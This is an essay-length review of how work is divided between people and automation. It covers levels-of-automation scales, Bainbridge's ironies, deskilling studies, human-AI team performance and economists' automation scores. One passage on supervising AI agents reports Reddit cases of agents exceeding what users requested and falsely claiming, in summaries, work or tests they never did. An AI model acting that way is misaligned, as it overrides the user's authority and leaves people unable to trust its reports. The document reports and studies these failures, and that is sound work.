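Suppose that in 10,000 orders the software misreads ten and misjudges ten unusual cases. Under Design A, the pharmacist catches only two of the misreadings, because the order on her screen looks normal, but eight of the misjudgements, because she thinks those cases through. Under Design B, she catches eight misreadings while confirming the details, but only two misjudgements. She misses ten errors under either design. But if a misreading costs $500 on average and a misjudgement $5,000, the missed errors cost $14,000 under Design A and $41,000 under Design B. Design B would be cheaper if misreadings cost more than misjudgements, as they could, since software that misreads a name may send the wrong medicine.

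An average level is therefore a poor summary of a design. The procedure is better because it makes the designer look at each stage, but it doesn't specify how much loss of skill is too much, or how to weigh a lighter workload against weaker awareness.

For air traffic control, Parasuraman and his co-authors recommended high levels of automation for acquiring and analysing information, provided the equipment proved reliable. For decisions, they accepted high levels only where the risk was low, and otherwise wanted the computer to do no more than suggest an action. Design A follows this pattern.

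### How other scales differ

Researchers and regulators have produced many other scales. The table compares five, including one for AI agents.

| Scale | Made for | What increases with the level | The person's part one step below the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, 1 to 10 | Remotely controlled undersea vehicles | The computer's part in choosing and acting, then its freedom not to report | Hears what the computer decides to report |
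| Endsley and Kaber, 1 to 10 | Control tasks that change from moment to moment | The computer's part in monitoring, generating options, selecting and implementing | Monitors, and intervenes if necessary |
| SAE J3016, 0 to 5 | Road vehicles | How much of the driving, watching and handling of failures the vehicle does | Drives only outside the conditions the system is designed for |
| European aviation regulator, 1A to 3B | AI in aviation | The stages that AI carries out, as the user's authority shrinks | Has limited authority, when the system raises an alert |
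| Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 1 to 5 | AI agents | How far the agent works without involving its user | Approves certain actions |

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) examines intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved. Its taxonomy specifies who performs each of four functions, which shows differences that a scale of approval misses. Under "decision support", for example, the computer lists options and the person may add her own, whereas under a "rigid system" she has to choose from the computer's list. A rigid system would handle the morphine order badly if the best option was to ring the ward and the list didn't include it.

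SAE International, an engineering standards body, wrote J3016 to classify driving automation, and the US road safety agency adopted its levels. At level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road at all times. At level 3 the driver may stop watching but has to take over when the car signals. Level 4 removes that duty under certain conditions, such as in a mapped city in good weather, and level 5 removes it under all conditions. Level 2 and level 3 cars might look the same from the next lane, because the levels differ in whether the driver or the car has to monitor the road.

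*Guidance for Level 1 and 2 Machine Learning Applications* (European Union Aviation Safety Agency, 2024) classifies AI by its role in the four stages and by how much authority the user keeps. AI at level 1A supports acquiring and analysing information, and at level 1B it supports decisions. From level 2, it carries out decisions and actions itself. The user has full authority up to level 2A, partial authority at level 2B, limited authority at level 3A and none at level 3B. At level 2B, the user and the AI can adjust the division of work as they go. The detailed guidance covers only levels 1 and 2.

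For AI agents, Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang (2025) propose five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, named after the user's role. An operator directs the agent step by step, and a collaborator plans and works alongside it. A consultant answers its questions about preferences or expertise, an approver deals with risky actions and problems it can't get past, and an observer watches with an emergency stop. They treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, so a very able agent can have little autonomy if its designer makes it ask before doing anything. (The Human Agency Scale, by contrast, starts from how much human involvement a task needs.)

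The level numbers on these scales aren't equivalent. A level 4 car drives itself within its limits, while Sheridan and Verplank's level 4 computer only makes a suggestion. A manager who asks for "level 4" without naming the scale could get either.

### Whether levels help anyone choose

The most common complaint about levels of automation is that they describe designs without helping people choose between them. Sheridan replied in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the 1978 report was never meant to guide system design. SAE similarly presents its standard as a classification to help people communicate, not as a specification. This defence is fair for a vocabulary, but it doesn't apply to the 2000 procedure, which aims to guide design and depends on predicting how people will perform at each level.

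Jamieson and Skraaning argue in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that nobody can make those predictions for complex work. They quote a 1985 remark by Price, who helped develop the nuclear procedure, about the human performance data that allocation methods need: "Such data do not now exist, and they probably never will." The main pooled analysis of the experiments covered 18 studies, only four of which included participants who weren't students. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that levels might help predict performance on simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours. But they found little sign of a consistent effect for complex work, either in those four studies or in their own simulator study of licensed nuclear operators.

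Jamieson and Skraaning were answering David Kaber, Endsley's co-author, who had also reviewed the field's problems. Kaber acknowledged that the experiments gave inconsistent results, but he considered the levels useful and the best thing researchers had to offer designers, and he wanted to make them more detailed. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more detail would fix a faulty concept, and they don't think critics need a replacement before rejecting it. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, is more optimistic. The model treats a higher degree of automation as a trade-off, and he argues that both simpler and more elaborate versions of it can meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design.

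Practitioners also disagree about whether the levels are useful. Jamieson attended a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling where Clinton Chapman of Schlumberger, an oilfield services company, said a technical group had been studying the levels over five or six meetings. Chapman asked whether anyone found the concept useful, and nobody said yes. One workshop isn't much evidence, but these people had seriously tried to use the idea. PetroWiki, however, calls Sheridan and Verplank's list the most comprehensive available.

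Much of this dispute is about prediction, but levels of automation can also help a hospital make clear to everyone what its software is allowed to do. For example, a contract can state that the software may suggest a dose but not change one. The hospital will still have to test how well its pharmacists work with that arrangement.

### Who acts and who has authority

Sheridan and Verplank's scale combines several quantities that can vary separately. Levels 2 to 4 concern who produces and narrows the options, levels 5 and 6 concern permission, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the machine reports afterwards. Some ordinary arrangements don't fit any level. For example, a pharmacist might do all the checking herself while the computer blocks any dose above a fixed limit, which is close to Fitts and colleagues' proposal that machines monitor people. This isn't level 1, because the computer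 can overrule her, or level 10, because the computer does almost nothing.

Automatic emergency braking puts a driver in a similar position, but SAE's standard leaves it out. Jamieson and Skraaning ask how well a taxonomy can support design and regulation if it excludes systems that take over the braking. SAE can reply that it meant to classify sustained driving, not momentary interventions. That makes the scale tidier, but a car's level then doesn't indicate everything the car may do against the driver's wishes.

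*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* avoids the problem by recording who performs each activity separately from who has authority over it. Authority is assigned for each action, so one participant may propose an experiment, another approve it and a third stop it. An AI agent acting as a critic might find a serious flaw in a study but have no power to halt the work. Participants without formal authority over a decision can still influence it by choosing the options and evidence.

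The same framework sets conditions for meaningful human approval. The person must be able to inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation or refer it to someone else. The pharmacist's approval under Design B probably doesn't meet these conditions in unusual cases. She has the authority to refuse, but the screen shows her nothing that would lead her to, and the hospital may still hold her responsible if the patient is harmed.

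### Systems that change level during a task

Several airlines once wrote policies that defined their automation as a strict hierarchy of levels. They changed these policies after some experience with them, according to a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration that Jamieson and Skraaning quote. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately and in many combinations, which don't form a strict hierarchy. The revised policies let pilots use whichever combination suits the situation.

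Defenders of levels can answer that a level describes a machine's current setting. SAE applies its levels to the feature in use at a given moment, so a car can pass through several levels in a single trip. The NRC staff describe a 1993 framework by Hilburn and colleagues that records authority and also what triggers a change in automation, how often the automation changes, and whether the human and the machine divide the task, hand it over whole or transform it. The staff also report that all the papers they reviewed on keeping people involved favoured changing the allocation during use over fixing it in advance, and that most favoured human control of the change.

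These additions make the description more accurate, but Jamieson and Skraaning point out that if every stage has its own scale, and every scale shifts with circumstances, researchers end up describing individual situations and can no longer offer designers general predictions. An engineer building one system may find an accurate description of that system more useful than a general prediction. She would at least need to specify which changes can happen, who starts them, and how the other party finds out.

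### An agent that plans, acts and revises

The four-stage model suits a system that passes information forward from sensors to action. An AI agent usually repeats the stages many times within one job. For example, an agent that receives the morphine order might search the patient's record, find no history of opioid use, and decide to ask the ward. If a nurse replies that the patient came from another hospital, the agent could request that hospital's records, revise its view of the order, and draft a recommendation.

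In this example, the agent acted before it had finished acquiring information, and it made several decisions itself, including which records to request and when to stop looking. A designer who set "acquire information" to a high level of automation and "decide" to a low one would have reserved only the last decision for the pharmacist, though she may think she had reserved them all. If the agent had stopped after the first search, the pharmacist would have received a confident recommendation based on half the history.

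Requiring approval for every step would restore the pharmacist's control but would take too long. If an agent takes 200 steps in an hour and each approval takes 30 seconds, the approvals would take 100 minutes. Someone therefore has to choose which steps need a human check. Setting permissions by type of action seems more workable than setting them by stage. The agent might be allowed to search records freely, message the ward and log what it asked, and propose a change of dose for approval, but never to release a medicine itself. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* similarly suggests that people delegate routine and reversible actions broadly and require stronger authorisation for costly, risky or irreversible ones.

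The stages are still useful within each cycle. When an agent makes a mistake, it helps to know whether it missed a record, misread it, chose badly or did something other than what it chose. A designer can also consider how detailed the user's control should be. Hornbæk and colleagues describe an analogy with riding a horse, in which the rider holds the reins loosely on a familiar path and tightly when the horse goes wrong. Drivers who share control with a car might set only the destination, or also choose when to change lanes, or control the distance to the car in front. Similarly, an agent's user could set the goal, approve the plan or direct the individual steps. The levels proposed by Feng, McDonald and Zhang fit this way of working better than the older scales, because they describe when the agent involves the user and don't assume a fixed order of stages.

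The NRC staff write that AI agents differ from the most advanced adaptive automation they reviewed only in that the older systems left the decision to a person. This may be accurate, but much of the older advice on safe design relies on a person making the decision.

### Whether the middle levels suit AI

The NRC staff found that the papers they reviewed "overwhelmingly" favoured moderate automation, which they place at levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The usual reasons were that moderate automation keeps operators engaged and aware of the situation, and preserves their skills. Many papers also warned against automating everything that engineers could automate.

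The finding is weaker than it appears, partly because the staff don't report how many papers recommended each level. They also left out research on driving, which they considered too different from controlling a nuclear plant, although driving is one of the main settings where people supervise a machine that does most of the work. Even a count of recommendations would measure agreement among researchers, not how well the designs performed, and most of the frameworks with a qualitative basis derive from the same two sources, the 1978 scale and the 2000 model.

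The review's advice is also somewhat inconsistent. Nearly all the papers on keeping people involved recommended that humans keep the decisions, but at levels 5 and 6 the computer has already selected an action, and the person only approves or vetoes it. A design that truly left the decision to a person would be at level 4 or below. One engineer could follow the review's advice by building software that ranks possible treatments, and another by building software that starts a treatment unless somebody objects within a minute.

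Some of the arguments for middle levels should also apply to AI, because they rest on facts about people. A pharmacist who never judges unusual orders will probably get worse at judging them, whether the software uses a neural network or a table of rules. But people also need enough time to check what they approve. A pilot can often compare a suggested manoeuvre with her instruments in a few seconds. Someone who receives a forty-page analysis from an AI model may need hours to check it properly, and an error in it may be as fluently written as everything else. If she has only ten minutes, she will approve nearly everything and find out later what happened, so a system designed for level 5 will operate close to level 7.

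Human approval may also become less useful as machines get faster or more accurate. When a person could judge an older system's proposals better than the system could, waiting for her approval usually improved the result. If an AI system judges a certain kind of case better than she does, her vetoes may block more good decisions than bad ones. The hospital might then do better to use a higher level of automation for those cases and give her more time for the rest, unless it has reasons other than accuracy to want her approval.

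The older research therefore supports starting with middle levels of automation for AI when a person has enough time to check each proposal and enough information to disagree with it. It gives much less support to having a person approve a long piece of work only at the end. A hospital could test whether its pharmacists' approval is an effective check by inserting known errors into the software's proposals during a trial and counting how many the pharmacists stop.

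## What sharing a task does to the human's part

Typologies encourage designers to treat tasks as separate items, as though moving one to a machine left the others unchanged. Many human factors researchers think this is the basic mistake in assigning tasks by type. Once software takes over part of a job, the person who does the rest may get out of practice, lose track of events, and take on new duties such as monitoring the software. So even a designer who knows exactly how well people do each task today may misjudge how well they will do the tasks that remain.

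### The tasks that automation leaves behind

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made the classic case for this view, drawing mainly on examples from industrial process plants. Designers who see operators as unreliable end up practising leftover allocation, which gives the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks the designers couldn't automate, with little support. The operator usually has to monitor the automatic system and take over if it goes wrong.

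Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overcorrects and makes the output swing around the target. After years of monitoring, an operator may have become inexperienced again, and if the readings swing, she can't easily tell whether the plant has a fault or she has misjudged her correction. She also usually takes over because something is wrong, which is when she needs more skill than average.

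The operator also needs an up-to-date mental model of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to a sudden alarm has no time to do this. General knowledge of the plant takes longer to build, because people develop it by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

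People can't concentrate on an uneventful display for long, so monitoring it requires an alarm, and then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task" when a computer decides faster than the operator and takes more into account. The operator can then judge only whether the computer's decisions look acceptable. If the company installed it because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail when they disagree.

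Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get so little practice at work. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the idea to the profession's own remedies. Engineers use training, procedures, design and automation to control human variability, but few of these would work without that variability. Bainbridge had noticed one example of this, in which companies train operators to follow instructions, then rely on them to think in situations the instructions don't cover.

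Her paper is a short argument that draws on a few earlier studies, and it doesn't measure the size of any of these effects.

### The substitution myth

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, objected to function allocation itself. They argued that lists of what people and machines do better cannot improve coordination between the two, because automation changes the nature of human work and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. They proposed asking how to get people and machines to work well together instead of asking which should do what.

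The lists assume that a machine can replace a person in a system without changing the rest, an assumption critics call the substitution myth. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (Shukla, Bui et al., 2025) explains that this assumption treats the abilities of people and machines as fixed, whereas automation gives people new strengths and weaknesses that are hard to predict.

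A small experiment shows how automating one task can affect the others. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, had twelve pilots fly a simulator while following a path, watching lights and gauges, and finding and destroying ground targets. Only the targeting was ever automated. Under full automation, the computer found the target, chose the weapon and fired. Under partial automation, the pilot decided whether to fire.

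Pilots followed the path less accurately when they did everything by hand than under either form of automation. But they responded faster to the lights and gauges under partial automation than under full automation, even though they had more to do. Hancock had expected full automation to give the best results on the remaining tasks. He also suspected that being responsible for a weapon without controlling it would be stressful.

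Part of the result may have a simpler explanation. Hancock told the pilots that after the fully automated trial he would ask how many targets the system had destroyed correctly, so they had to keep count. The counting made the trials harder to compare, but many real jobs also require people to account for what a machine did.

### Why designers still have to decide

The substitution myth is a good reason to distrust a task-by-task comparison, but designers still have to decide who does what, even with the Un-Fitts list or advice on how humans and machines can get along. Jamieson and Skraaning, who have some sympathy with Dekker and Woods, list questions that came up when they planned control rooms for highly automated nuclear plants. One was whether a single operator or the whole crew should communicate with the automated agents, which is itself a question about allocation.

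Bainbridge also allocated tasks by how much time a failure leaves to respond. Failures that allow only seconds go to a machine, as in the nuclear guide. If nobody can build a reliable enough machine and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. If there are several minutes to respond, a person can work out what is happening and shut the process down. For failures in between, operators can gain time with responses that practice has made automatic, which requires frequent sessions on a realistic simulator.

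Designers therefore need to compare whole arrangements, including the monitoring, handovers and practice that each one creates, instead of comparing a person with a machine on each task. This is more work, and it requires predicting how people will perform under each arrangement.

### What happens when the automation fails

Researchers have tried to make that prediction with the "lumberjack effect", named after the notion that taller trees fall harder. The idea is that more automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this idea and the 2014 meta-analysis behind it. Jamieson and Skraaning criticised that meta-analysis, which pooled 18 studies, for relying mostly on students.

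Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the conditions from least to most automated, ranked the results, and used Kendall's tau to calculate how well the two rankings agreed. Tau runs from −1 to 1, and is positive when the results tended to rise with automation and negative when they tended to fall.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
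| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance when the person had to take over after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The workload result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The rankings also counted only whether differences were significant, so a tau of −0.34 shows that people tended to do worse after a breakdown, but not how much worse.

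The pattern was stronger in six experiments where automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. The average for taking over was −0.90 in these experiments, so the researchers recommended keeping people involved in decisions wherever a takeover might matter. Many designers would like to use this rule, but the evidence for it is weak because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Across the meta-analysis, each increase in automation seemed to bring both more benefit and more risk, which gives no support to the idea that a medium degree is best.

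The evidence from nuclear simulators is different. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalysed four nuclear simulator studies and found little support for the effect:

- In a 1998 study, experts had classified six scenarios by level of automation. Depending on the formula, almost any classification turned out to be possible.
- In one of two studies from 2002, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on performance after failures, workload or awareness. Most participants were engineers who worked alone, which may have affected the result.
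- In the other, licensed operators became more aware of the situation as automation increased, the opposite of the prediction.
- In a 2009 study, automation took the plant from a cold start to half power. The researchers found 17 probable cases of operators losing track of events, but after experts examined them, they concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning's main test, reports rising awareness among licensed crews and none of the expected effects on workload or on performance after failures. Wickens and colleagues replied that this was the wrong kind of failure to test, because a valve in the plant failed while the automation, a system that guided crews through procedures, kept working. Good guidance might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve, but the lumberjack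 effect concerns what happens when the guidance itself is missing or wrong.

They also objected that the study had no measure of routine performance and only eight crews per condition. In its awareness test, operators had to identify the important readings but not report their values, so an operator could score well without knowing whether the valve was open. The operators' own ratings of being out of the loop did fit the prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning answered in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

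I think the objection about the valve is the strongest, because it means the two sides were partly studying different events. The control-room results are evidence that automation doesn't necessarily make experts worse at handling faults in the plant. They don't show what the same crews would do if the procedure system told them to open the wrong valve, which is closer to the problem of AI giving a confident wrong answer.

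### Doctors who had become used to AI

These experiments usually last hours, but skill may fade over months. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such a decline in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 and used it for some examinations but not others, depending on the date.

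The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the AI system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A loss of skill or attention would explain the fall, but so might other changes. The study was observational, and the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 patients they examined with AI, which is also below the original rate. Unless the AI was useless, this suggests that something else had changed. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the later period, up from 795 in the earlier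 one, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed.

The study is still a serious warning, because it involved real patients and measured a result that matters to them. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then have all of them work without it.

### When a person and an AI work on the same task

Even without any loss of skill, a person and a machine that each perform well may not perform better together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

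The combinations did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the combination 90%. Both results fit the overall pattern, in which combinations tended to gain where people were better than the AI and to lose where the AI was better.

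Arithmetic helps explain the losses. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right, and a person overrules ten of its answers. Each overruling either corrects a mistake or creates one, so she improves the result only if at least six of those ten answers were wrong. The AI made only ten mistakes, so she has to find most of them, which someone worse at the task than the AI will often struggle to do.

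Human-AI combinations lost on average on decision tasks, such as classifying an image or forecasting demand, and did significantly better on creative tasks, such as producing a text or picture. One plausible reason is that creative work is easier to divide. A person can choose the theme of an advertisement and have the AI produce twenty versions, but if both diagnose the same scan, they duplicate each other's work.

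The contrast between creation and decision tasks is one of the more useful results for anyone assigning work by type, but only 34 of the 370 effects came from creation tasks, and their average gain, 0.19, was not clearly different from zero. The evidence that creation tasks did better than decision tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence that humans and machines together beat the better of the two alone at creation tasks.

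The experiments were all published between January 2020 and June 2023, so the averages describe older systems. If the pattern still holds, human review now lowers accuracy in more kinds of work, because AI has improved since then. In more than 95% of the systems studied, the AI gave input and a person then made the final decision, whereas an AI agent may now make hundreds of decisions before anyone sees the result.

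Later research covers actual workplaces, but it consists of opinions and case studies, so it can't replace a new version of the 2024 comparison. Armstrong and Shah (2026), in *Humans in the Loop*, summarise three years of interviews and workshops with more than fifty companies. They report early evidence that people can complete a task with generative AI without retaining the knowledge involved, and conclude that users still need enough expertise in the subject to check the AI's output. Shukla and colleagues read more than 120 articles by designers of websites and apps, along with 62 Reddit posts and their comments. The designers were mostly optimistic about handing over repetitive work, but some worried about losing skills, and one doubted that AI saved any time once checking was counted.

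### Switching tasks as conditions change

If people lose skill and awareness when a task is permanently automated, designers can instead automate it only some of the time. *What to Automate* (2013) blames many of the problems with automation on designers who fix its type and level in advance. In adaptive automation, the system changes how much the machine does during the work.

The trigger for the change can be a request from the operator, an event such as an engine failure, a drop in measured performance, a sign of strain such as a faster heartbeat, or the clock. Each has a weakness. For example, an overloaded operator may be too busy to ask for help, a drop in performance may come too late, and a heartbeat can speed up for reasons other than strain.

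Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes studied adaptive automation for the US nuclear regulator in *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation* (2020). They cite limited research suggesting that it improves performance, helps operators understand the automation, and perhaps helps them notice when it fails. But they found the regulator's guidance insufficient for reviewing how such systems are configured or what triggers a change. Earlier work for the regulator had also found little guidance on when to choose adaptive automation over a fixed division of tasks.

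Switching control burdens people in ways that a fixed division of work does not. Hancock notes that this burden arises whenever they take, give up or resume control. If an operator needs ten minutes to understand the state of a process, but the system takes back control after eight, she never catches up. A trigger that is too sensitive could also switch control back and forth while conditions hover around the threshold, so designers need a minimum time between switches or separate thresholds for handing over control and taking it back.

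Sharing a task also requires settling whether the operator or the machine decides who has control. If the operator decides, she may keep control when she is too tired to use it well. If the machine decides, it may take control from someone who has noticed a problem it can't detect.

Bainbridge suggested a simple version in which operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. The Polish doctors still did almost half their examinations without AI, but their detection rate in those examinations fell. If AI caused the drop, regular practice was not enough to prevent it. Practice may work better when people also get feedback, such as a report of what they missed.

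### Working out what each side needs from the other

Interdependence analysis is a way to plan the cooperation that Dekker and Woods called for. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) set it out in *Coactive Design*, for teams of people and robots. The designer divides the work into steps and lists the capacities each one requires. For every step, she judges whether each candidate, as the main performer, could do the whole step reliably, do it with some risk of failure, contribute but need help, or not do it at all. She also judges whether the others could help and, if so, whether their help would be necessary, make the step more reliable, or make it more efficient.

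The ratings show where one party depends on another, and the designer turns these dependencies into three kinds of requirements. Observability means that each party can see what it needs to know about the other's state and progress. Predictability means that each can anticipate what the other will do, and directability means that each can influence the other's actions.

The table applies the method to an AI agent asked to fix a clinic's booking website, which sometimes gives two patients the same appointment. The ratings are invented and cover only one alternative, in which the agent is the main performer and the clinic's manager supports it.

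| Step | The agent | The manager's help | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | Can contribute but needs help | Necessary: she knows which bookings clashed | The agent can ask her, and she can see what it has already tried |
| Change the program | Can do it reliably | Impossible: she doesn't write software | A record of each change, for somebody who does |
| Test the change | Can do it, with some risk of failure | More reliable: she knows about odd cases, such as twins who share an appointment | The agent lists its tests in advance, and she can add to them |
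| Put it online | Can do it, with some risk of failure | More reliable: she knows when the clinic is quiet | The agent announces the time, and she can delay or reverse the change |

A rule that gave each step to the better performer would probably give the agent all four. The analysis might do the same, but it would also show that the agent needs a way to ask about clashes and the manager needs a way to reverse the change. It could also show that nobody involved can check the program.

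The method's ratings are judgements, its table grows quickly with more performers, and it has no rule for choosing an arrangement. Johnson's team used it to prepare for a 2013 competition in which people controlled simulated robots remotely. The team came first, but possibly for other reasons.

More recent work has tried to make this approach easier to use. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, reviewed 120 articles and produced fourteen guidelines, such as presenting current data alongside past and expected values. They revised the guidelines after trials with eight practitioners and then thirteen more. The trials tested whether practitioners could apply the guidelines, not whether people work better with the resulting designs.

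### The new work of supervising agents

AI agents create tasks for people that wouldn't appear in any list of the tasks people did before. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for cases where an agent did a job in a way the user didn't expect, such as exceeding the request or falsely reporting that something was done. They excluded cases where the agent lacked the ability to do the job. An AI classifier found 4,367 posts with at least one such failure, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories.

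That is under 3% of the posts, but it isn't a failure rate, because people don't post about every job, many of the posts weren't about a particular job, and the classifier missed about a third of the failures in a test sample. Most of the larger communities were about coding or running models, so other kinds of work may produce different problems.

One new task is specifying the work. A short instruction such as "fix this code" leaves the agent to decide how, so the user has to think about both the result she wants and the methods she would not accept. Mittal and colleagues cite a study by Pochampally and others in which users often regretted delegating when an agent went beyond the authority they had meant to give it, even if they rated the result a success.

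One of the most common failures users met was an agent that kept running, and using up time and computing power, without making progress. A spending limit or an automatic alert would catch this better than a person watching the screen, for the reasons Bainbridge gave. Other failures are harder to catch automatically. For example, an agent's summary may list tests that the agent never ran, so the user needs a separate record of what it did.

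In a follow-up study, 73 experienced users rated descriptions of the failures. They considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice, which is a problem for anyone relying on a human check. The study collected opinions and did not test whether users would notice the failures. People who had experienced a failure thought it more noticeable than people who hadn't. Experience may have taught them what to look for, but people who missed a failure couldn't report it, so they would count as not having experienced it.

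Errors planted to test a human check can also give supervisors practice, and Armstrong and Shah suggest rewarding workers for their vigilance. Bainbridge had warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. An employer could reduce this problem by telling staff that some errors are planted and later revealing which ones, so that they can judge the real error rate.

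Finally, someone has to fix what went wrong, which may mean undoing changes and explaining the job again. One user in the Reddit posts complained that supervising an agent took several times longer than doing the work.

Whether delegation saves time depends on how long the human spends specifying, checking and repairing the work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a report takes an analyst four hours. With an agent, she spends half an hour specifying it and an hour checking it, and one report in four needs three hours of repair. She averages two and a quarter hours per report, saving almost half her time. A colleague who knows the subject less well could also write the report in four hours, but he takes three hours to check the agent's version. If his other figures are the same as hers, he averages four and a quarter hours, so he would be better off writing it himself, although the task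 and the agent are the same.

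## Scoring tasks for what AI can take over

Labour economists give each task or occupation a single score for how far machines could do the work or help with it. This lets them study millions of workers at once, but it leaves out differences between workers, such as how quickly each can check an agent's report.

The scoring schemes differ in what they score, the question the raters answer, who the raters are, and the form of the result. These differences can matter for a task such as "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies", from the O*NET database, which combines a decision about a patient's treatment with a message to a pharmacist.

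### Routine and non-routine tasks

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) wanted to explain why industries that adopted computers employed more graduates. They called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and non-routine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them down. They also separated manual work from information processing, which gave them four kinds of task. For example, moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line is routine manual work, while persuading a client is non-routine information processing.

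They predicted that cheaper computers would replace people in both kinds of routine task and raise the productivity of people who solve problems or communicate. To test this, they combined US government job descriptions with employment data for 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s, people did less routine work and more non-routine analysis and communication, especially in industries that were computerising quickly. The same shift happened within occupations and at every level of education, so a better-educated workforce could not be the main explanation.

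The theory described those decades well, but its examples soon went out of date. Autor and colleagues gave driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque as non-routine tasks. Ten years later, Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, quoted these examples to show how fast the boundary had moved, since engineers could by then automate many tasks of both kinds. Machine learning had removed the need to write down the rules. Because the definition depends on what programmers can specify, a task can become routine without itself changing. Autor and colleagues had allowed for this, writing that such tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computers and mentioning neural networks in a footnote as a technology under development.

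### Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks

Frey and Osborne argued that computers could do almost any task, given enough data, unless it involved one of three engineering bottlenecks. These were perception and manipulation (such as handling odd-shaped objects in a cluttered room), creative intelligence, and social intelligence, which covers negotiation, persuasion and care. They expected all three to protect jobs for the next decade or two.

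Frey and Osborne scored whole occupations rather than individual tasks. Together with machine-learning researchers, they read the O*NET descriptions of 70 occupations and judged whether state-of-the-art equipment could do all the tasks of each job, if enough data were available. They labeled an occupation 1 if they thought it was fully automatable and 0 otherwise. They then used a statistical model based on these labels to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. About 47% of US jobs were in occupations with a probability above 70%. Coelli and Borland (2019) traced most of the headlines about robots taking nearly half of all jobs to this study.

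The technological forecast was too cautious about creative and social work. Frey and Osborne thought the main obstacle to creative computers was that nobody could state human creative values clearly enough to program them. Language and image models avoided this problem by learning from things people had already made. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, cite an experiment in which people rated jokes by an early version of ChatGPT as at least as funny as jokes by humans, and a study in which several language models averaged 82% on tests of emotional intelligence, against 56% for people. A model that picks the right test answer about an angry customer might still handle a real one badly, but a task's creative or social content is no longer enough reason to expect that a person will keep it. Broady and colleagues also describe a narrowing gap between robots and people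 in perception and manipulation, citing robots that can play badminton or recover a dropped object.

The 47% figure did badly as a forecast of employment. Coelli and Borland wrote six years later that the predictions had been "anything but accurate". The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that occupations grew by an average of 12.9% between 2014 and 2024, about twice the 6.5% it had projected. Frey and Osborne did say, however, that they were examining only the jobs that technology could destroy, not those it might create.

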